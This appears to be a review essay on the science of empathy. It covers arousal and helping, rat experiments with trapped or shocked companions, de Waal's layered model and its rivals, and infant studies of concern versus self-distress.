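Batson treats personal distress and sympathy as two different reactions to a person in need. Developmental psychologist Nancy Eisenberg hypothesizes that which one someone feels depends on how intensely they tend to react and how well they regulate the reaction. Either may begin with sharing the other person's feeling. If the shared feeling stays moderate, attention remains on the other person and sympathy can develop. If it becomes too strong, it is unpleasant enough to draw attention back to oneself, and the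 result is personal distress. Researchers have also tested this hypothesis in infants.

Self-reports are a poor test, since people know they are supposed to feel concern. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore also measured heart rate and facial expressions in an experiment published in 1989. Adults and children watched a film about a family in need and then had a chance to help. Those whose hearts slowed while they watched were more willing to help. Adults who looked sad or attentive offered more help, and children whose faces showed distress tended to offer less.

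Heart rate normally slows when people attend to something outside themselves, so the result fits the hypothesis. It would also fit the explanation that people who follow a film closely are more likely to respond to the request at the end.

Evidence on regulation is less consistent. Many researchers use respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the rise and fall of heart rate with each breath, as a rough index of the capacity to regulate emotion. Eisenberg hypothesized that children with higher levels would be more sympathetic. In 1996, Eisenberg and colleagues found this pattern in boys but the reverse in girls. Miller and colleagues reported a third pattern in 2017, in which children with moderate levels were the most prosocial.

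Some inconsistency is what the hypothesis predicts if researchers look for straight lines. Suppose helping *H* depends on arousal *A* as follows:

*H* = *bA* − *cA*²

With *b* and *c* positive, helping rises until *A* = *b*/2*c* and falls after that. If a film is mild enough that everyone stays below the peak, more arousal will go with more helping. If it is harrowing enough that everyone passes the peak, more arousal will go with less helping. A film in between may produce no correlation. The hypothesis can therefore fit any result unless researchers measure a wide range of arousal in one sample or specify beforehand where the peak should be.

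Batson's design, which varies how easily people can leave, would test the hypothesis more strictly. Overwhelmed people should help when they can't leave but go when they can, while moderately aroused people should help either way. *Why help others?*, a review, concludes that moderate personal distress can promote helping in rodents and young children. Because a distressed helper may want only relief, more helping at moderate arousal isn't enough to show more sympathy.

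### Rats and their trapped companions

Batson had applied the same question to rats before the Elaine experiments appeared. In *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific*, Lucke and Batson (1980) asked why rats stop working for food when another rat is in distress, as Church's rats had done. In two experiments, they found evidence of sensitization, in which earlier shocks make an animal jumpier, and of conditioning, but no clear evidence that the rats cared about the other rat. They concluded that the rats' "concern is for themselves".

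Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, tested what rats would do if they could help another rat. They put one rat in an arena with a cage-mate shut inside a narrow tube. Only the free rat could open the door, and it had to work out how without training. If it hadn't opened the door after a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway.

Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats (all six females and 17 of the 24 males) came to open the tube regularly, after about seven days on average. Only five of 40 control rats did. The controls had an empty tube, a tube holding a toy, or an empty tube and a free cage-mate behind a screen. The regular openers settled on one technique and stopped being startled when the door fell, so they seem to have opened it on purpose.

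In another version, with two tubes, rats opened one containing a cage-mate about as quickly as one containing five chocolate chips. They left some of the chocolate for the cage-mate in about half the trials. However, *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) found that rats taught beforehand to open the door did so more often for a cage-mate than for nothing but less often than for food.

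Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues call this evidence for the biological roots of empathy. They conclude more cautiously that rats open the door to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", which leaves open whether the rats act from personal distress or sympathy. They doubt that the free rats were just silencing alarm calls, because they heard such calls in only 15 per cent of their sound samples. But a rat might act to stop an unpleasant sound even if it is only occasional, and the calls were more common in the first three days, when the rats were still learning. The trapped rat's struggling and smell could also have distressed the free rat.

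### Whether the rats wanted company

Rats like company, so they might have opened the door to be with the trapped rat. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave nine experienced rats a tube that opened into a separate arena. These rats went on freeing the cage-mate for weeks, although they couldn't meet it afterwards, and gradually stopped opening an empty tube.

However, all nine had first spent 12 days in the original arrangement, where opening the door gave them contact with the freed rat. The review *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* reports that Silberberg and colleagues (2014) tested rats without that history. These rats were significantly slower to open the door when it never led to contact than when it did. In a further control, experienced rats kept trying even though their action no longer released another rat, which suggests that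 persistence is weak evidence of a wish to help. Silberberg and colleagues also found that freed rats often went back into the tube, so being in it may not have been very distressing after the first few sessions.

Several later experiments bear on the objection, with mixed results. According to *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, still opened a tube containing chocolate but tended not to open one holding a cage-mate. If they had wanted company, they should have opened both tubes. But a calming drug might also make company less attractive, since frightened animals seek each other out. And if the drug worked by making the free rat less upset, the result fits a desire to relieve its own distress at least as well as concern for the cage-mate.

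The same experimenters found that the rats with the largest stress-hormone responses to a trapped cage-mate helped least. Together with the drug result, this roughly fits Eisenberg's hypothesis, which would predict that too little distress leaves a rat unmotivated to help and too much leaves it unable to. But the two findings come from different animals and different measures, so nobody has yet shown how helping changes across the full range of distress.

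In experiments that used water to cause distress, rats opened a door to let a soaked companion out of a pool, but didn't open it when the pool was dry. However, *Are Rats Empathetic?*, from Silberberg's laboratory at American University, reports that rats were drawn to the pool even when no rat was trapped in it, so the water itself may have attracted them. In a stronger version of the test, the door let the wet rat into a third chamber where the helper couldn't join it, and *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* recounts that rats still opened it. The same review describes rats that had learned to free cage-mates from tubes and then kept opening the tubes when they were empty, which the rats studied by Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues did not do.

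Carvalheiro, Seara-Cardoso and colleagues (2019) came closest to Batson's design by adding a dark compartment to the arena. Rats dislike bright places, so the compartment let the free rat escape both the light and its trapped cage-mate. All the free rats learned to open the tube except one that could escape, but those that could escape took significantly longer. The door opened sooner when either rat explored more, but the trapped rat's struggling made no difference to the timing.

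Almost every rat helped despite having an exit, which suggests concern, but the rats were slower to help, which suggests they were seeking relief. Neither inference is secure. Spending time in a pleasant dark room would delay even a rat that cared about its companion, and a rat that only wanted relief might still come out for social contact, which was available throughout.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore varied escape and company separately in *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*. Free rats first learned to open the tube for chocolate by touching a sensor five times. They then had up to 15 minutes to open it in each session.

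| | Company possible afterwards | No company possible |
|---|---|---|
| No dark room | Quick opening throughout | Slower each session, until they stopped |
| Dark room available | Slower opening | Opening continued |

The top row supports Silberberg, because rats stopped helping when they had neither the prospect of company nor an exit. The bottom row is more surprising. An exit should reduce helping if rats help to relieve their own distress, but rats without the prospect of company kept helping when they had one. Han and colleagues take this to mean that relief from distress supports helping. This is closer to Eisenberg's idea than to Batson's, since a rat that can calm down may be better able to act. The dark room may also just have made the sessions less unpleasant. Han and colleagues conclude that rats mainly want company and interesting surroundings, and that empathy may not be what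 keeps them helping.

The desire for company probably explains much of the original result. The pool experiment with the third chamber is the best reason to think it doesn't explain all of it.

### Levers that shock a neighbour

Company matters less when an animal can only prevent harm. Du and colleagues mention a 1964 experiment in which monkeys refrained from pulling a chain that brought them food but shocked a companion. They point out that the monkeys may just have been avoiding an unpleasant side effect.

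Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, ran a more controlled version. A rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet, and the researchers noted which it preferred. For the next three days, pressing the preferred lever also gave a one-second shock to a rat in the adjacent compartment. The rats at the levers had themselves received four shocks beforehand. To measure how far each one changed its mind, the researchers calculated a switching index:

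SI = (*S*_baseline − *S*_shock) / (*S*_baseline + *S*_shock)

Here *S* is the share of choices that went to the preferred lever, measured before and after that lever began to deliver shocks. A rat whose share fell from 70 per cent to 30 per cent would score 0.4.

On average the rats switched away from the harmful lever, but they varied widely. Nine of 24 significantly reduced their use of it, by 25 to 80 per cent, and most of the rest kept using it. A few sometimes stopped pressing altogether, and one of these gave up 32 of 60 chances to eat.

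In one control group, the neighbour received the same shocks, but at moments unrelated to the rat's choices. None of those eight rats switched levers, so a neighbour's distress doesn't make rats avoid a lever unless they can link it to what they did. Rats that had not previously been shocked themselves showed no significant change as a group, in line with the experiments on freezing, although the researchers urge caution about that comparison.

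The rats' reluctance to harm a neighbour depended on how much food they had to give up. When the harmful lever gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, three of seven rats still switched to the harmless lever. At three pellets to one, none of 11 did. Long training also removed the effect, which suggests that habits are less sensitive to what happens to others. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later version by Hess and colleagues in which rats could spare the neighbour only by going without food. Female rats tended to give more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes.

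The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences brain cells, into the anterior cingulate cortex, the region Carrillo and colleagues had recorded from. Rats given muscimol kept pressing the harmful lever more than rats injected with salt water (*p* = 0.016, one-tailed). They still collected their food normally, so the drug hadn't made them generally sluggish.

If the region is needed for catching another's pain, this result seems to connect contagion with considerate behaviour. But the drugged rats froze about as much after a neighbour's shock as the others did, whereas silencing the region had reduced freezing in earlier work. Freezing was rare in both groups, so there may have been little to reduce. The rats also received the drug for every session from the baseline on, so we can't tell whether it stopped them from feeling something, from learning which lever caused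 it, or from using what they had learned.

Even if the rats did feel something, it may have been plain discomfort. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues acknowledge that a selfish explanation could suffice, since a neighbour's reactions may upset a rat or make it fear for its own safety. Rats also switch levers to avoid loud noise or bright light, so switching levers does not by itself show concern for another rat.

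### Telling concern from relief-seeking in an animal

An animal that only wants relief from its own distress should accept any way of getting rid of the signs of its companion's distress, while one that feels concern should accept only a way that helps the companion. Researchers could test this by giving a rat one lever that frees its companion and another, easier lever that closes a soundproof, opaque and airtight shutter between them. If the rat keeps choosing to free its companion despite the extra effort, a desire for relief can't explain its choice.

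Some evidence suggests that many rats would be content to block out another rat's distress without relieving it. Lavery and Foley reported in 1963 that rats pressed a bar to turn off recorded squeals, which helped no other rat, and pressed it even more to turn off white noise.

The experiment would need a counterpart to Batson's distressed participants, to show that the shutter gives relief. The same rats could hear a harsh noise from the companion's side while it is empty, and they should close the shutter if it gives relief. They should also have another rat to sit with throughout, so that freeing the companion brings no extra company. They should never before have met a rat they had freed. Hachiga and colleagues (2018) came close to this when they let rats choose between releasing a trapped rat and joining one that was already free. The rats chose the two about equally often, which is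 hard to reconcile with much concern for the trapped rat.

Attention to results would be a further sign. If a lever stops working, a rat that wants its companion out should try something else or give up, rather than keep pressing as Silberberg's experienced rats did. It should also act when it knows that the companion is trapped but can't see, hear or smell it, though a rat that doesn't act may only have forgotten. Humans can keep an absent person's trouble in mind, which is partly why the escape design works on them.

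Even a rat that passed such a test might not be feeling sympathy. Batson (2009) thinks that much helping by children and nonhuman primates is probably not based on empathic concern. It may not be altruistic, or it may have some other altruistic source. Batson considers the latter possibility worth exploring, and the empathy-altruism hypothesis was not meant to rule it out.

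## The layered account of empathy and its rivals

Batson separates personal distress from sympathy, but the primatologist Frans de Waal sees personal distress as the basis of sympathy. In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), he compares empathy to a Russian doll, with emotional contagion as the innermost figure and more complex responses around it. He uses "empathy" broadly, so that merely being affected by another's feeling counts.

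### From contagion to targeted help

The core of de Waal's Russian doll model is the automatic matching of another's state, which Preston and de Waal's perception-action model describes. This matching produces contagion and, often, personal distress. When an adult punishes an infant rhesus monkey and it keeps screaming, other infants may embrace it, mount it or pile on top of it. De Waal thinks they have caught its distress and are trying to reduce their own.

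The next layer is sympathetic concern, in which an animal also takes some account of the other's situation and tries to improve it. The best-studied example is consolation, where a bystander reassures one of the parties to a fight, for example by putting an arm around the loser. Researchers have recorded hundreds of cases in chimpanzees. Bystanders made contact with victims more often than with aggressors, and more often after serious attacks than after mild ones.

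The outermost layer adds perspective-taking, which allows targeted helping, or help that fits the other's particular need. At Arnhem Zoo, a chimpanzee called Krom spent over ten minutes tugging at a tyre that held water and hung at the end of a log, behind six or more other tyres. After she gave up, Jakie, a seven-year-old she had once looked after, pushed the other tyres off one by one. He kept the last one upright as he carried it to her, so no water spilled. De Waal accepts that such anecdotes can be interpreted in several ways. Here, Jakie seems to have understood what Krom wanted, but nothing shows that he felt any of her frustration.

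De Waal claims that contagion supplies the motive for the outer layers of empathy, not that it explains them by itself. Without shared feeling, he argues, perspective-taking would be "a cold phenomenon" that could lead to torture as easily as to help. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* likewise treats shared emotion as necessary but not sufficient for full human empathy.

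### Three claims in one image

The image of the doll combines the claim that contagion evolved before concern and perspective-taking with the claim that it appears before them in each child. It also suggests that concern and empathic perspective-taking still need contagion to work.

One ability could evolve before another, appear before it in development, or be necessary for it, and any of these could be true without the others. Sexual reproduction is far older than speech, yet children talk years before puberty. Two of the small bones in the human middle ear evolved from jaw bones, but hearing doesn't depend on chewing. Milk teeth come in before adult teeth, but adult teeth work well without them. Dependence can also arise late in evolution. Human wounds don't heal properly without vitamin C from food, but animals healed their wounds long before our ancestors lost the ability to make the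 vitamin. And if two abilities mature together, one can depend on the other without appearing after it.

The dependence claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version says that concern requires a person to catch some of the other's feeling every time, while the weak version says only that they must have been able to catch feelings while growing up. An adult who helps without sharing any distress would refute the strong version but not the weak one.

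Only studies of children can settle the developmental claim. Other animals and clinical cases bear on the other two.

### Consolation in apes, monkeys and voles

In 2008, de Waal considered consolation typical of apes and virtually absent in monkeys. Even macaque mothers didn't comfort their own young after a fight. He argued that to console another individual, an animal must attribute the feeling it has caught to that individual, which takes a sense of self. He therefore expected advanced forms of empathy to go with the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror, which researchers had by then reported in great apes, dolphins and elephants.

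Rhesus monkeys show signs of contagion but don't console, which suggests that contagion isn't enough to produce concern for others. The layered account predicts this for a species that has only the core, but it would also be possible if contagion and concern were unrelated. Finding a species that consoles without contagion would better distinguish the two accounts.

Later research found that some monkeys console others, as apes do. *Monkey see, monkey feel* (De Oliveira Terceiro, Willems and colleagues, 2021) lists Tonkean macaques among the species that console, but not Japanese macaques, baboons or lemurs. Dogs, wolves and members of the crow family may console as well. The prairie vole, a small rodent that forms lasting pairs, is the strongest counterexample to the link between consolation and mirror self-recognition, because it consoles but is not known to recognise itself.

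In a 2016 experiment that Adriaense and colleagues discuss, experimenters separated two prairie voles that lived together. They either left one alone or gave it five light shocks, each paired with a tone, over 24 minutes. The other vole witnessed none of this, but when the two were reunited, it groomed its partner sooner and for longer if the partner had been shocked. The grooming seems to have helped, because shocked voles were more anxious afterwards than unshocked ones if they rested alone, but not if they had company. Prairie voles didn't groom distressed strangers more than usual, and the closely related meadow vole, which doesn't form pairs, didn't console at all.

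The voles also matched their partners' stress. When a clear, perforated barrier kept the pair apart, the observer's level of corticosterone, a stress hormone, rose. Across nine pairs, differences in the shocked voles' levels accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the observers' levels. When the two could touch, the observer's level didn't rise.

As Adriaense and colleagues point out, an observer might therefore groom its partner to calm itself. But if grooming were a general way of coping with stress, both voles should have groomed more, since both showed signs of stress. Only the observer did. However, the shocked vole had recently been in pain, which may have made it behave differently for other reasons.

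The experimenters also blocked the receptors for oxytocin in the observers' anterior cingulate cortex, the region involved when rats and mice respond to others' pain. Consolation disappeared, but blocking the receptors in a neighbouring region had no effect. The drug may have stopped the voles from catching stress, which would be strong evidence for the dependence claim, or it may only have stopped them from acting on it.

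Marmosets offer a test of whether consolation depends on contagion, because some of them consoled a groupmate without visible signs of having caught its arousal. De Oliveira Terceiro and colleagues studied 16 marmosets in four groups. While the rest of its group was outdoors, they teased one animal at a time with a grape until its tail fur stood on end, a sign of arousal. In control sessions, the animal got to eat the grape. When the others came back, they were more likely to raise their own tail fur if the first marmoset had done so. They also tended to approach it to sit close, groom or share food, instead of waiting for it to come to them, even when their own tail fur was flat.

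The researchers conclude that the marmosets weren't just calming themselves. But the result also counts against the dependence claim, because if marmosets that had caught no arousal still offered comfort, they didn't need contagion to do so, at least on that occasion.

However, a marmoset with a flat tail may not have been calm. The researchers classified each animal by checking its tail fur every 30 seconds in the first three minutes, so they could have missed weaker or briefer arousal. They also analysed only the first contact in each session, which left a small, uneven dataset.

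### What most consolation studies leave out

Most other studies can't test the dependence claim, because researchers seldom check whether the consoler has caught the victim's feeling. Adriaense and colleagues object that the layered account encourages this omission. Researchers who assume that contagion is the core of every outer layer can take a hug after a fight as evidence of shared distress without measuring any.

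Researchers often support this inference by pointing out that animals console friends more than strangers. But strangers are stressful, and an animal may neglect them for that reason. In experiments that Adriaense and colleagues cite, blocking the hormonal stress response produced contagion between strangers, in both mice and people, while inducing stress weakened it between familiar partners.

Hormone levels can be ambiguous too. In one experiment, dogs were friendlier to a companion after hearing recordings of its whines. Their cortisol stayed high, whereas it fell after a stranger's whines. But it was already high at the start, so the companion's whines may have kept the dogs upset, or the dogs may just have been slow to calm down.

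Some better evidence for the layered account comes from young bonobos. Those that regulate their own emotions well console others more often, as one would expect if consolers have distress of their own to manage. But calmer bonobos may simply be more sociable.

De Waal and Preston defend the layered approach by arguing that people who study each aspect of empathy separately lose sight of the "functionally integrated whole". They may be right, but critics dispute that the aspects are integrated, and researchers can only show that they are by measuring them.

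The evolutionary claim has more support. Animals as distantly related as zebrafish and mice show what looks like contagion, while consolation is present in one vole species but absent in a close relative, and macaque species differ in the same way. Widespread traits are usually older than patchy ones, which suggests that contagion came first. However, de Waal traces empathy to parents who noticed and responded to their offspring's needs, and so raised more offspring. If he is right, caring for others may be about as old as catching their feelings, at least in birds and mammals.

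### Sharing, understanding and caring in people

Psychopathy is the usual example of understanding others without caring about them. Newen and colleagues argue that people with psychopathy or narcissistic personality disorder can be very good at taking others' perspectives while feeling little concern. They take this as evidence against de Waal's Russian doll model, in which perspective-taking depends on concern. But de Waal accepts that perspective-taking can occur without emotional engagement, and his model includes only the kind that comes with it. Psychopathy may even support the dependence claim, if people who share little of what others feel use their understanding to exploit them.

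It isn't clear how much psychopaths share other people's feelings. In *Primate empathy*, Yamamoto writes that they never feel others' suffering as their own, while Adriaense and colleagues cite research on psychopathic offenders in which contagion occurred without any increase in prosocial behaviour. A brain-imaging experiment published by Meffert and colleagues in 2013 may explain the disagreement. Offenders with psychopathy responded less than other men to films of hands in painful or affectionate contact, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt. These offenders seem able to share feelings but less inclined to.

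Preston and colleagues defend the Russian doll model in a similar way, arguing that narcissistic people can still share feelings, though to a lesser extent or with less motivation. Newen and colleagues reply that narcissistic people often seem to take others' perspectives with little or no shared feeling. If so, people don't need to share a feeling each time they work out what someone else feels, but shared feeling may still have helped them learn what others' emotions are like.

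De Waal's 2008 paper also describes autistic people as deficient in both empathy and imitation, as one would expect if a single mechanism underlay the two, but this now looks too simple. The psychologist James Blair argued in 2005 that autism mainly affects working out what others think, and less clearly affects emotional responses to them. In 2010, Bird and colleagues found that weaker brain responses to another person's pain were associated with alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own feelings, and not with autism itself. Many autistic people have alexithymia but many don't, so researchers who fail to measure it can mistake its effects for those of autism.

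If Blair is right, psychopathy and autism are roughly opposite cases, which suggests that sharing other people's feelings and understanding them rely on partly different processes. Adriaense and colleagues also report brain imaging evidence that the networks involved in sharing a feeling are mostly separate from those involved in compassion, though separate networks can still depend on each other.

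To refute the dependence claim, critics need an example of someone who cares about another person without sharing their emotion. Newen and colleagues suggest an anaesthetist who sympathetically calms a frightened patient without catching the fear. Such doctors probably exist, and they would count against the strong version of the claim. But they may well have caught fear often as students, so they may not refute a weaker version in which caring depends only on having shared emotions in the past.

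People born unable to feel pain have no pain of their own to draw on when they judge someone else's. In 2006, Danziger and colleagues found that such patients judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, although they tended to underrate it when they saw an injury without the victim's reaction. So people can recognise a feeling they have never had. These patients have known fear and grief, though, and may share the unpleasantness of another person's pain without its particular quality.

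Drugs allow a more controlled test. Mischkowski and colleagues reported in 2016 that paracetamol, a common painkiller, reduced people's empathy for others' pain. De Waal would predict this, but if the drug dulls emotions in general, it could weaken concern directly rather than by reducing contagion.

### Yamamoto's combination model

Yamamoto replaces the layers with three factors, matching, understanding and prosociality, none of which has to come first. One, two or all three can be present, which gives seven possible combinations. In Yamamoto's reading of the Russian doll model, matching comes first, then prosociality and finally understanding, so a strictly layered account allows only three of the seven.

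| Factors present | Yamamoto's examples | Allowed by strict layering? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Emotional contagion, mimicry | Yes |
| Matching, prosociality | Approaching a distressed companion without knowing what is wrong | Yes |
| Matching, prosociality, understanding | Sympathetic concern, consolation | Yes |
| Prosociality | Food sharing, rescue by ants | No |
| Understanding | Outwitting a rival, enjoying an opponent's suffering | No |
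| Matching, understanding | Knowingly sharing a feeling, envy | No |
| Prosociality, understanding | Targeted helping | No |

De Waal would accept several of the combinations in the lower half. The 2008 paper says that some altruistic behaviour has nothing to do with empathy, and cold perspective-taking is de Waal's own idea. The real disagreement with Yamamoto is over whether targeted helping is based on shared feeling, as de Waal believes.

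Yamamoto's main evidence comes from chimpanzees in neighbouring compartments. One needed a stick or a straw to get juice, and the other had seven objects to choose from. The helper chose a suitable tool when it could see the problem, but couldn't tell which tool its partner needed when an opaque partition blocked its view. Helpers mostly waited for the partner to ask, though, so understanding a need didn't automatically lead them to help.

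That result is compatible with de Waal's view that understanding needs a motive. The experiment didn't measure whether the chimpanzees caught their partner's frustration, so it doesn't show that they helped without sharing any feeling. The evidence for Yamamoto's model therefore has the same gap that Adriaense and colleagues find in studies of consolation.

Yamamoto also compares species. Capuchin monkeys choose to give others food but are poor at understanding what others need, while chimpanzees understand more but seldom offer help unprompted. Across 15 primate species, spontaneous giving occurred only in those where group members other than the parents do much of the childcare. This is good evidence that understanding and prosociality can evolve separately. But it isn't evidence about matching, the factor that matters most for the layered account. Yamamoto acknowledges that there isn't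 yet enough evidence for the model.

Newen and colleagues object that Yamamoto would have to count ants as empathic for rescuing each other, even if the ants register no feelings. The objection is partly unfair, since Yamamoto treats the factors as components and says outright that understanding alone isn't empathy. Newen and colleagues instead propose a profile of five abilities: registering another's emotion, registering their situation, taking their perspective, behaving flexibly, and coordinating socially. They score the skills that make up each ability as 0, 2 or 4 and average the scores.

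By that method, rats and mice average 0.4 for perspective-taking, while great apes, dogs and wolves, and the crow family each average 2.8. Yet rodents get the top score for consolation. One would expect an animal with only the doll's two inner layers to show concern without much perspective-taking. But the evidence for consolation in rodents is weak. Newen and colleagues rate it only suggestive, and *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* states that nobody has described consolation in commonly studied rodents.

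### Findings that would count against each model

The evolutionary claim would be hard to defend if careful tests found concern in several groups of animals that had never had contagion. A single species wouldn't be enough, because it might have lost contagion after concern evolved.

Researchers could test the dependence claim by repeating the vole experiment with a drug that stops observers from matching their partner's stress but not from detecting it. If the observers still consoled, the strong version would be false. If they stopped, researchers would need to check that they still groomed unstressed partners normally, because the drug might just have made them less active. To refute the weak version, researchers would have to prevent contagion from birth and find that the voles still consoled as adults.

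The combination model is harder to refute because it allows all seven patterns. It would lose its appeal if the factors never varied independently in practice, for instance if every treatment that weakened matching also weakened helping. The profile account does not specify what depends on what, but it predicts that species with similar profiles will respond similarly in complex situations, so large differences between such species would count against it.

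De Waal and Yamamoto agree about consolation more than their diagrams suggest. Yamamoto places sympathetic concern and consolation where all three factors overlap, so they require matching, as in de Waal's model. If the flat-tailed marmosets really were calm when they comforted their companions, and did so out of concern, both models are wrong about them.

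## How responses to distress change in the first three years

If de Waal is right about development as well as evolution, children should catch distress before they feel concern. The psychologist Martin Hoffman proposed the best-known version of this sequence. In the first stage, contagious crying, a baby feels global distress, with no clear sense of whose it is. Later, she starts to see that someone else is upset but still responds as if the distress were her own, perhaps by sucking her thumb or climbing into her mother's lap. In the second year, she tries to help, at first by offering whatever comforts her. Hoffman described a boy who fetched his own mother for a crying friend, although the friend's mother was there too. Eventually, the child understands that other people have feelings and needs of their own, and her distress turns at least partly into concern.

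Hoffman attributes this change mainly to the self–other distinction. Once a baby can tell that distress belongs to someone else, the same arousal that made her seek comfort can motivate her to help. Researchers usually test for an explicit version of the distinction by secretly putting a red mark on a child's nose and showing her a mirror. A child who touches her own nose recognises herself. Many children first do this around the middle of the second year.

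In *Concern for Others in the First Year of Life* (2013), Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues rejected three assumptions behind this theory: that young babies can't distinguish themselves from others, that they can't feel concern, and that they become distressed because they mistake another's distress for their own. They argue that concern needs only an implicit self–other distinction, which babies have long before they recognise themselves in mirrors. In their view, babies can feel both concern and self-distress (as infant studies usually call personal distress) from early on, and which one they show depends largely on how well they regulate their arousal.

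So the two sides disagree about more than when concern first appears. Hoffman thinks that the distress children catch from others becomes concern, whereas Davidov and colleagues think that concern exists alongside that distress.

### Staged accidents

Early studies couldn't settle this because they usually began in the second year. *When do children begin to care for others?* (Paulus, Becher and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential one that Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues published in 1992. It used reports from home of how children reacted to simulated distress, such as trouble breathing or a bumped head. At 18, 21 and 24 months, the researchers also watched how the children reacted to strangers who pretended to be in pain. Self-recognition was associated with more concern and more attempts to help. Hoffman would predict this, but children who mature quickly might reach both milestones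 early without one depending on the other.

Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler started with younger infants in *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011). They followed 37 infants in overlapping age groups, each for a short time, and joined the results into one longer sequence (an accelerated longitudinal design). At home, each mother pretended to hit her finger with a toy hammer and, separately, to bump her knee. She acted upset for a minute each time and avoided eye contact so as not to invite a response. The infants also watched a one-minute video of a crying baby.

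Infants in one study showed modest concern before their first birthday, and it increased gradually, with no sudden change in the second year. Attempts to help were rare in the first year and then became much more common. A summary in Developmental Science's *Is Empathy Learned--or Are We Born with It?* (2012) states that all the infants showed "genuine empathy", a much stronger claim than the researchers' "modest levels".

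Thirty-seven infants is a small sample, so for *Caring babies* Davidov and colleagues followed 165 from the Jerusalem area. They visited each infant at home at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months, and 147 remained at the end. At each visit, the mother pretended to hurt her finger, the experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and the infant watched a 50-second video of a crying baby. For comparison, the mother read aloud from a science textbook, again without eye contact, and the infant watched a video of a baby babbling.

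Coders scored each response from 0 to 3. To score for concern, an infant had to look at the victim with a sober, sad or sympathetic face, and she scored higher if the expression was stronger or lasted longer, or if she also leaned in or made sympathetic sounds. Inquiry meant trying to work out what was wrong, for instance by looking back and forth between the mother's face and her finger. For self-distress, fussing or a wary face scored 1, whimpering 2 and full crying 3. Helping, which included pats, hugs and offers of a toy, had a separate scale.

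At three months, the infants averaged 0.64 for concern when someone was in distress and 0.25 when nobody was. At six months, the averages were 1.02 and 0.27. The coders could hear the crying and might have seen concern because they expected it, so another coder rated some of the six-month videos without sound or any other sign of what the infant was watching. The ratings were still much higher for the distress episodes.

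These infants were therefore responding to something about the distress, but the concern scale can't show whether they cared about the victim. A sad face directed at a crying person earns points for concern, but mild contagion would look the same. The self-distress scale picks up only infants who are visibly fussy, wary or crying, so an infant who had quietly caught some of her mother's sadness would count as concerned.

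Smiles make the infants' faces even harder to interpret. In at least one of the three distress episodes, 69 per cent of the three-month-olds and 83 per cent of the 12-month-olds smiled. Davidov and colleagues think that many of these infants were trying to engage the victim, because smiling wasn't associated with less concern. That seems reasonable, but it implies that an infant's expression may not match its feelings, so a sober look isn't necessarily a sign of concern.

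### Whether self-distress comes first

According to Hoffman, self-distress should be common in the first year and then give way to concern. Davidov and colleagues instead found that self-distress stayed low from 3 to 18 months. At 3 and 6 months, it was no higher when someone was in distress than when the mother read aloud or a baby babbled. About two-thirds of the infants at each age showed no self-distress in any of the three distress episodes.

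This is evidence against a stage in which babies can respond to distress only by becoming upset. But it does not show that concern developed without contagion. The recordings that made infants of the same age cry in other experiments were long or intense, whereas these episodes lasted a minute at most, and the two simulated ones grew milder towards the end. The infants may have been able to catch distress but not heard enough of it to do so.

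Paulus and colleagues object that reading aloud is too dull a comparison for an adult suddenly crying out, since infants might frown at anything surprising and emotional. They therefore added a condition in which the experimenter read a supposedly funny book and laughed loudly for a minute. They tested 127 infants in a large European city at 6 and 18 months, and also tested a random half of them at 10 months and the other half at 14. They used the scoring scheme from *Caring babies*.

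The table compares how infants in the two studies reacted when the experimenter pretended to be hurt. For Paulus and colleagues, the later averages are the starting level plus their estimates of change.

| Average score, 0 to 3 | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 14 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (Davidov and colleagues) | 0.72 | 1.13 | – | 1.24 | – | 1.33 |
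| Concern (Paulus and colleagues) | – | 0.32 | 0.42 | – | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Self-distress (Davidov and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.17 | – | 0.21 | – | 0.19 |
| Self-distress (Paulus and colleagues) | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The studies agree closely on concern by 18 months, but at six months they differ by 0.81 points, four times the growth in concern between 6 and 18 months in *Caring babies*. The Jerusalem coders may have given more credit for faint expressions, or their experimenter may have been easier to see, since the one in the other study hurt her foot about two metres away. Either way, how coders treat small movements of a baby's face heavily affects whether concern seems to be present early or to emerge in the second year.

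At six months, infants scored slightly higher for concern when the experimenter cried than when she laughed (0.32 against 0.15, *p* = 0.001), a difference that surprise alone can't easily explain. By 18 months, concern at laughter had dropped to 0.07, so the response had become much more specific to distress. Inquiry took longer to become specific. It was equally high for crying and laughter at six months, and higher for laughter at ten months.

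Paulus and colleagues consider the six-month response too slight and ambiguous to count as concern. Their best evidence is that infants who scored higher for concern also scored higher for self-distress, with correlations of 0.42 for the experimenter's injury and 0.26 for the mother's. They found these correlations even though coders had to give a 0 for concern if the expression appeared while the infant was crying from self-distress, which should have lowered them. At later ages, they found no significant correlation. In *Caring babies*, concern and self-distress were either unrelated or negatively related.

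Self-distress peaked at 14 months and fell by 18 months, while concern kept growing. Paulus and colleagues see this as support for the idea that self-distress turns into concern, but the timing doesn't fit very well, because most of the growth in concern came before self-distress began to fall. Concern grew by 0.52 points between 10 and 14 months, and by only 0.28 points as self-distress fell. The evidence for the peak comes from the 58 children tested at 14 months, who were not the children tested at 10 months. Davidov and colleagues didn't test at 14 months, so they could have missed a short peak.

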